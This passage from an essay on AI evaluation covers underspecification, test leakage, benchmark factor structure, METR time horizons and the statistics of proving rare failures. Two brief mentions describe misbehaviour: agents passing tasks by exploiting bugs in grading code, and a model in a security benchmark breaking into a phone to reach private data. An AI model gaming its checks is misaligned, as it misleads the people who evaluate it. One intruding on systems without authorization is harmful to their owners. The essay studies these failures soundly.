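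People who favour structured priors, which are assumptions that make some worlds more probable than others before any data arrive, would reject the equal weighting of worlds. For Cara, −97 and 103 are less likely than 3 and 3, and someone who loves four westerns will probably like a fifth. They could add that equal weighting is itself an assumption, since worlds that are equally likely when we measure taste in stars are not equally likely on some other scale. Nickel answers that this makes validation circular, because a test that depends on an assumption about the world can't also confirm that assumption. He is right about the log, which contains no evidence on the pairs it leaves out, but the random sample of a thousand pairs would test the assumption along with the recommender. Where nobody can draw such a sample, as with next year's office work, any claim about the whole population depends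 on the prior, and evaluators should say which prior they used.

The weakest part of Nickel's argument is the step from film ratings to language models. Nickel represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Socrates, is a, human), and defines the task as judging whether any possible triple is true, with every triple weighted equally. With a million subjects, a million objects and a thousand relations, there are 10¹⁵ triples. Nearly all of them are false, so a program that always answers "false" would score almost perfectly. He proves the result for triples only under a simplifying assumption about the relations, and leaves the general case to later work. It is unclear how anyone would write a credit memo as a set of triples. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for an office assistant, although one of its premises still applies. Written facts are also heavy-tailed,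 as Nickel notes of Wikidata and other large collections, so questions that evaluators take from the web will mostly concern subjects that many people write about.

### Equal test scores from different models

Gaps in the data also affect what a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The developer gets one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave very differently from each other on other kinds of data. This resembles the example of Cara's missing ratings, except that here the data fit many trained models instead of many possible worlds.

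D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary ImageNet test pictures, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which use deliberately altered inputs or particular subgroups.

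| Test pictures | Average score | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The average fell because of ordinary distribution shift. The growing spread is the sign of underspecification, because the copies had the same design and training data. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones, so the developer could not have found the sturdier copies by picking those with the best test scores. The scores of a stronger classifier trained on far more data still varied by 1.9 points on the contrast test.

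The medical experiments should worry the hospital more. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions varied more on this camera than on the standard test set, and sampling error would not easily explain the difference. Two versions gave about equally accurate probabilities on the four familiar cameras but not on the fifth. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Its accuracy on some skin types varied between versions, but chance could explain most of that variation. Still, two chest-scan classifiers with the same score on last year's archive may perform quite differently on a new machine, and the hospital can't determine from the archive whether it bought the better one.

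D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model does better on the data by learning the wrong thing. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks also helped on held-out pictures, so any model trained to do well on that data would tend to use them. With underspecification, a good model may fit the data as well as a bad one, but neither the training nor the ordinary test favours the good model.

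The effect persists in newer language models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognising language model with six different seeds. The word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, differed between seeds by at most 0.04 points on recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. For a model with a language component four times as large, the differences were up to 0.06 and 2.66 points. The larger model was trained with only three seeds, and three runs usually span a narrower range than six, so the smaller spread on Common Voice may not mean that size helps.

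Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, provide better evidence about the effect of model size. They measured how much language models trained from different seeds disagree when predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, as one would expect if heavy-tailed data do less to determine how models handle rare cases. Larger models moved back towards agreement late in training, but smaller ones never did. Scale therefore seems to reduce this kind of arbitrariness, at least on ordinary text, though models that agree can still be wrong.

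An evaluator can test a finished model on the new camera, but because of underspecification, the result may not hold for the next version, even if the developer changes only the random seed. The evaluator also has to anticipate the new camera, which is much easier for a chest-scan classifier than for an assistant that might encounter any situation in an office.

### Training environments and leaked test items

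Developers can also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a software environment and is rewarded for success. This data isn't passive in Nickel's sense, because the developer builds the environments. But developers will naturally prefer tasks that are easy to simulate and that software can score, so the environments are again a convenience sample. Suppose an agent trains in a hundred simulated offices, none of which contains a file it is forbidden to open. One training run might produce an agent that would ask before opening a forbidden payroll file, and another might produce an agent that would open it without asking. Both would complete their training tasks and earn the same reward. Adding a hundred more such offices would not reveal the difference, but adding one with a forbidden file might. This is an inference from the experiments on classifiers and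 speech models, neither of which involved such agents, but the reasoning is the same.

Gathering more data can even make a test worse. Developers who collect text from the web will also collect published test questions, often with their answers. Suppose that a share *c* of the test items has leaked into the training data, that the model gets all of these right from memory, and that its success rate on comparable new items is *p*. Its expected score is then

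*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

We would expect a model to score 76% if its true rate were 76% and no test items had leaked, if its true rate were 70% and a fifth of the items had leaked, or if its true rate were 52% and half had leaked. More test items from the same source would narrow the sampling margin around 76% but would not help tell these cases apart. This calculation is a simplification, since a model may forget an item it has seen, or do better on new items because it has practised on similar ones.

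An outsider can rarely calculate *c*, because that requires the training data. Even with the data, searching for exact copies would miss translated and reworded questions. A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, keep them secret, and compare the scores. If the new questions are no harder, a clear drop suggests that leaks inflated the old score. Secrecy only prevents leaks, so if the same people write the new questions in the same way, an office assistant is still tested only on tasks they happened to think of.

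## Whether a limited set of tasks can stand for general ability

Employers routinely judge people on whatever tasks an interviewer thought of. A candidate for an accounting job spends an hour on problems, and the employer infers how well she would do thousands of other tasks. This inference is reasonable if performance on all those tasks depends on a few underlying abilities, because the employer can then measure those abilities with a short test and use them to predict how she would do on the other tasks. If the same were true of AI systems, it would matter much less that nobody can list every office task or draw from the list at random.

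### The reasoning behind intelligence tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this by a general factor, a single ability that contributes to all of them. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score *s* on a test is

*s* = *ag* + *e*

where *g* is the person's general ability, *a* is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on *g*), and *e* covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. With scores on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. Psychologists observe the correlations and work back to the loadings.

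Item-response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, applies the same idea to single questions. It gives each person an ability *A* and each question a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In its simplest form,

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(*D* − *A*))

Someone who gets half the questions of difficulty 3 right has an ability of 3. By the formula, she should get 88% of the questions of difficulty 1 right, even if nobody has asked her one. The questions she answered need not be a random sample, but the new questions must depend on the same ability, and somebody must know how difficult they are.

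We also need a reason to call that ability intelligence, or skill at accounts. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. High correlations between scores on the questions don't establish it, since a mathematics test written in difficult English may mostly measure reading. Psychologists therefore look for evidence outside the test, such as whether its scores agree with other tests of the same ability and predict grades or job performance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that AI evaluators may confuse the quality they care about with the metric they use for it, and then can't ask whether the metric is appropriate.

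Many AI benchmarks lack even the basic statistics needed for such an argument. *Measuring what Matters*, the review that found convenience sampling to be common, examined 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

### Evidence for a general factor in AI models

Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single component accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in scores among dozens of public language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, compared 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred a model with three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A small test could still measure three factors.

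Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, bases its Capabilities Index on the one-factor idea, using item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number per model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that combining so many benchmarks makes the number harder to interpret, because Epoch doesn't tie it to anything outside the tests.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Take six models from three generations, with invented scores:

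| Generation | Model | Letters | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 20% | 30% |
| First | B | 30% | 20% |
| Second | C | 50% | 60% |
| Second | D | 60% | 50% |
| Third | E | 80% | 90% |
| Third | F | 90% | 80% |

Across all six models, scores on letters and accounts correlate at 0.92, and a statistician would find a large general factor. But within each generation, the model that is better at letters is worse at accounts. An employer who chose between the two newest models by their scores on letters would pick the wrong one for accounts. She could infer from the general factor that F is better than A, but she could also have guessed this from their release dates.

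A factor found in benchmark scores may also reflect only the kinds of task that people turn into benchmarks. METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and so might overstate the real improvement.

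Uneven performance across tasks is compatible with a single general factor, though critics of the factor often cite it as evidence against one. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents, models that use tools to carry out a series of actions, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Writing that code may just be harder than monitoring runs, by about 2.4 points on the scale of the formula above. The differences do show that an evaluator can't assume that all the tasks in one line of work are equally hard for an AI system.

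A one-factor model can't explain two AI models swapping ranks from one kind of task to another by more than chance. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) report such a case in *PotARCin*. They started from 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that Chollet designed to test how well a system learns new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. They added five other tasks that use the same rule, in which the model has to write a program for it, judge whether five new pairs follow it, make up a new pair, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

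| Model | Standard puzzle | All five other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |

MiniMax leads by 9.5 points on the standard puzzles but trails by 18 on the harder criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Kimi by 24.2 points on the standard puzzles, but the two score about the same on the other uses.

All five models in the study scored between 25 and 52 points lower on the harder criterion than on the standard puzzles. This drop is less striking than the change in the models' order, because any requirement to pass five tests lowers the score. A model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models scored 7.4 to 18.5 points higher than independence would imply, which is consistent with some puzzles being easier than others in every format. No model managed all five uses on more than 8% of the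 50 new puzzles the team wrote. The team mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, and newer models may do better.

An examiner who sees a child solve such a puzzle can reasonably assume that the child could also recognise a wrong answer to it. Beger and colleagues stress that applying this inference to models depends on their misunderstanding things the way people do. In their data, models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave answers elsewhere that broke it. When another answer was wrong, it agreed with the model's correct program only 21.1% of the time.

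A small test can allow for this by varying its format. GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses on 20 puzzles. In another round on those puzzles, testing each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. Varying the use helped, but repeating one use would have found most of the problems too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most influential attempt to sum up an AI system's ability in one number, and unlike Epoch's index, it has an interpretable unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

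According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a clear criterion that software can check. METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

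The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the human time, *t*:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50%. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by *β*. The right side equals zero at the 50% horizon, which is therefore 2^(*α*/*β*). At the 80% horizon the right side equals ln 4, or about 1.39, so this horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*).

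The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply that *β* is about 0.41, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
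| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph of 50% horizons doesn't address reliability. The table supports him, because tasks must be about eleven times shorter for the model's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. The 99% row is not a real estimate. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

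The construct validity of the horizon depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. They mostly are on METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refitted the data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log *t*, and human time remained a good guide to how hard tasks are for AI overall. But the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

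How long a task takes people is a much poorer guide to whether an AI will succeed at any single task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with a two-hour task can't tell from the horizon which of these groups the task belongs to.

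METR does not claim that its horizons apply to all work. It found similar growth in other domains but different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A common factor might therefore help forecast how fast AI systems improve, but not what they can do in a particular office. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin judges the benchmark more harshly, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He notes that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalise mistakes, and he criticises the human testers as a small and biased sample.

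Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is large. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at no more than a few hours. That spring, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such comparisons that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about current abilities. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and OpenAI's staff choose what to give their agents. Still, a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks clearly doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon on research tasks in general.

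METR presented its latest evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody could have predicted how hard these tasks are from a time horizon for coding tasks. This doesn't prove that judgement is a separate ability, since the tasks may simply be harder than coding.

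### Too few long tasks

Before the November update, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) says it had only estimated how long people would take on 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of those tasks were uncertain.

To place a model on the scale, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

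Suppose a model completes all five of the longest tasks. If its true success rate on such tasks is *p*, the chance of five successes is *p*⁵, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.55. The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least 55%. Even this assumes that the five tasks are independent random draws from all tasks of that length. Running each task six times would give 30 results, but they would still cover only five tasks.

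With five successes in five, the usual formula for the standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives zero, as if the evaluator knew that the model never fails. For this reason, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend other methods for small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal approximation.

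Adding long tasks is expensive. If four people each spend 16 hours on a task, timing it takes 64 hours of work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere for expert work, that costs $9,600 per task, or $960,000 for a hundred tasks. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks and of failed attempts.

With so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees that a new model will continue the exponential trend if it solves just one more task than the previous model did.

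Tests with more items can also give too narrow a margin if the items are related, like the hospital's ten scans per patient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, popularised clustered standard errors, which allow for such groups, among AI evaluators. On some popular tests they were more than three times as large as the ordinary ones. For equal groups of *m* items with a correlation *ρ* between items in the same group, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

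1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In *PotARCin*, GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it did so on only 146 in both runs. Beger and colleagues pool the two runs as 800 evaluations. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.59 between the two results for a puzzle, so the variance of the pooled pass rate is 1.59 times as large as it would be for 800 independent puzzles. The 800 evaluations therefore give about as much precision as 500 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error grows from 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points. This correction is far too small to remove the change of order between Kimi and MiniMax.

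METR's 228 tasks also fall into 79 families. METR accounts for this by resampling families, tasks and runs to compute its intervals, which therefore show how much the estimate would vary with other tasks of the same kind, but not with a different kind of task. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of an early GPT-4 version fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says is natural when updating a pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. The sampling problem from the previous sections thus arose even within software engineering.

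### How test conditions change the score

A language model can't take most of these tests without a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The choice of harness can change the result more than the choice of model. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which succeeds the grid puzzles and requires the system to explore interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

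Both scores are correct, but they measure different systems. Someone comparing models from several companies should use the standard harness, while a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features may learn more from the higher score. Both should report the test conditions with any figure for "GPT-6 Astra", since Carro and colleagues include those conditions in the description of the system under test. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues add that when an agent's performance changes, it is hard to attribute the change to any one component.

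The effect isn't always so large. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 under the new one. But on the enlarged suite, the differences were very minor.

Scoring rules can affect results as much as software can. An agent sometimes passes a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a mistake in the program that checks its work. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 50 of 100 attempts are honest successes, 20 are cheats and 30 are failures. The success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts cheats as failures, 70% if she counts them as successes, and 62.5% if she excludes them. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not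 regard the figures as robust.

The test items may also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. We can't apply that percentage to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score as low as 84%. Auditors also found faulty items in SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of its FrontierMath benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

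Such faults matter much more when models score near the top of the scale than when they fail nearly every task. A gap between 80% and 84% on SWE-bench Verified could reflect better programming or better guesses about what the flawed tests accept, and neither larger samples nor clustered standard errors would show which.

### Studying one long task in depth

If a hundred long tasks are too expensive to run and software can't score the most important ones, evaluators can closely study a single real task, which researchers call an open-world evaluation. They give an agent a long task from outside the laboratory, read through what it did, and have experts judge the result. Chen and colleagues name this approach as one response to the difficulty of designing good metrics for agents, and argue that evaluators must examine everything an agent did to see whether it took shortcuts.

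METR did something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. After interviewing two of the most active contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version.

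Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, although many weren't very original. A benchmark that only recorded a pass or a fail would have missed most of this. METR could also compare costs directly, and estimated that the models were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

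These figures apply to the speedrun. It is an unusual piece of research, with a single number to improve and a public record of every previous step, and METR had good practical reasons to choose it. More runs would make the result for the speedrun more precise, but they wouldn't help with other research. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of all research tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but an evaluator who runs one task a thousand times will get a figure near 90% or near 10%. In general, if *B* is the variance in success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task, the variance of an average over *n* randomly chosen tasks with *r* runs each is

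*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nr*)

With only one task, more runs don't reduce the first term, and the evaluator can't estimate *B*, because that requires at least two tasks.

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, tests whether agents can break into real phones, databases and networks that contain no planted weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes how Irregular tracks partial progress, for example by installing an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has very probably got past the browser's limits. Irregular has to guess the difficulty of each target beforehand, and it doesn't draw conclusions from one challenge alone. It compares scores only between agents that faced the same versions of the same systems at the same time, since an update or a newly published weakness can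 change how hard a target is.

A single success can still show that an agent is able to do something. In one phone challenge, a model combined several weaknesses to reach private information without authorization. This shows that the model can break into a phone, even if the phone was not typical. Irregular would have learned much less from a failed attempt, because another run, a different harness or a larger budget might have succeeded.

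## How many trials it takes to show that serious failures are rare

A single break-in proves that an agent can break into a phone. But an employer who wants to know that her assistant will almost never send the payroll file to a client needs a long run of trials in which that doesn't happen. The number of trials she needs depends mostly on how rare the failure has to be.

### What a clean record rules out

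Write *p* for the true failure rate and *n* for the number of trials, drawn independently and at random from the target population. The chance that every trial passes is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ exp(−*np*)

If the failure rate *p* equals 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is about 5%, because exp(−3) is 0.0498. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely, so after *n* clean trials the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*, because exp(−4.6) is about 0.01. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which gives about 3.7/*n* at 95% confidence.

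For a perfect score on the hospital's 1,000 scans, the 3/*n* bound guarantees a success rate above 99.7%, compared with 95.7% from Hoeffding's inequality. Even with the sharper bound, showing that failures are very rare takes a lot of testing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
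| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

A developer who has run 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost a million failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

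More generally, showing that *N* uses will contain fewer than *k* failures on average takes 3*N*/*k* trials without a failure. To show that a service with ChatGPT's traffic fails less than once a day, its developer would need 7.5 billion such trials, or three days of the service's entire traffic. Nobody needs such a low rate for minor errors like a wrong date in a meeting invitation. The number of trials required becomes a problem when a single failure does serious harm, or when the system has so many users that even a tiny failure rate harms many people.

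### Aircraft and reactors

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli started from a typical requirement for flight software, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows testing more than ten.

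These times are only the average wait for one failure. To be 95% confident that failures are this rare, the engineers would have to test for three times as long without seeing any, which means about 340 years instead of 114.

An obvious reply is that engineers don't test a finished program and leave it alone. They find bugs and fix them, and the trend in the failure rate may show how good the program has become. Statisticians call models of this trend reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the failure rate by about four:

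ln(failure rate per input) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × (number of the bug)

A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement allows a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The model predicts that the program will meet this requirement once engineers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, which means waiting 340,000 years for it to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model can't save much time because engineers have to see a bug before they can remove it, and seeing a very rare bug takes about as many trials as showing that it is absent.

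In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) found the same diminishing returns in several sets of debugging data. He also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use. A system with 10,000 such faults would still fail about twice a year, each time because of a fault that realistic testing was unlikely to find.

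Repairing a fault can introduce a new one, so for safety-critical software Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new program and counting only the failure-free trials since the last repair. A developer who retrains a language model after each failure arguably has even more reason to restart the count, since retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure.

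A feasible number of trials can show that a system meets less extreme requirements. A reactor protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. He reports that engineers ran a test of this kind on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after its licensing. But he also writes that the tests in the software's evaluation, though intensive, were not a statistically representative sample of the demands in real operation, so nobody could derive a failure rate directly from them. Experts who weighed all the evidence agreed on 1 in 1,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 originally required, and a review of the wider plant found this was enough.

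People fly safely on aircraft whose software nobody tested for 10¹⁰ hours. Littlewood agrees that some systems have achieved very high reliability, and that the service records of recent airliners support the claims their makers made beforehand. But he argues that tests before release could not have established those claims. Equally competent engineers have also built systems that failed, and he gives the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example.

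Unlike these engineers, AI evaluators can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel and don't have to wait for a ten-hour flight to finish. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a month in use, and that engineers can test on ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement. But the testing is that short partly because the system is rarely used. An assistant that handles billions of requests needs billions of trials to show that it fails as rarely per month, however fast each trial is.

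Cost then limits how many trials can be run. If a short answer cost one cent, three million would cost $30,000, but three million runs of an agent at $10 each would cost $30 million. Somebody also has to decide whether each run was a failure, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because, unlike with most AI systems, there is a known human failure rate to compare them with. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring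 the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs roughly a hundred deaths.

By September 2025, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had published figures for 127 million miles without a human driver. Even if those miles had included no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The record at that point was therefore too short to show, from deaths alone, that Waymo's cars had a lower death rate than human drivers.

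Less severe crashes are much more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people, and they probably also kill fewer if whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary collisions but weaker for a rare software fault that causes only fatal crashes. Waymo also updated its software over those miles, and under Littlewood's strict rule each update would restart the count.

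An AI office assistant lacks some of these advantages. There is no official count of how often human staff send payroll files to the wrong person, and it is less clear which minor mistakes would predict major ones.

### Forecasting the worst case from a smaller test

If direct testing takes too long, evaluators can try to get more information out of each trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by drawing on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may still have a 1-in-500 chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close the model came to failing on that query, which a pass alone does not show.

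Write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a small number of shapes that the upper tail of a distribution usually takes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, after a transformation of the probabilities. It implies that

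−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*^*d*

where *C* and *d* are positive constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −log *Q*:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

An evaluator who collects one answer to each of 1,000 queries would most likely see no failures. If she measures the elicitation probabilities instead, she can estimate the first three rows and extrapolate to the last two. She would then expect a release with 100,000 queries to include a query that elicits a failure about a third of the time.

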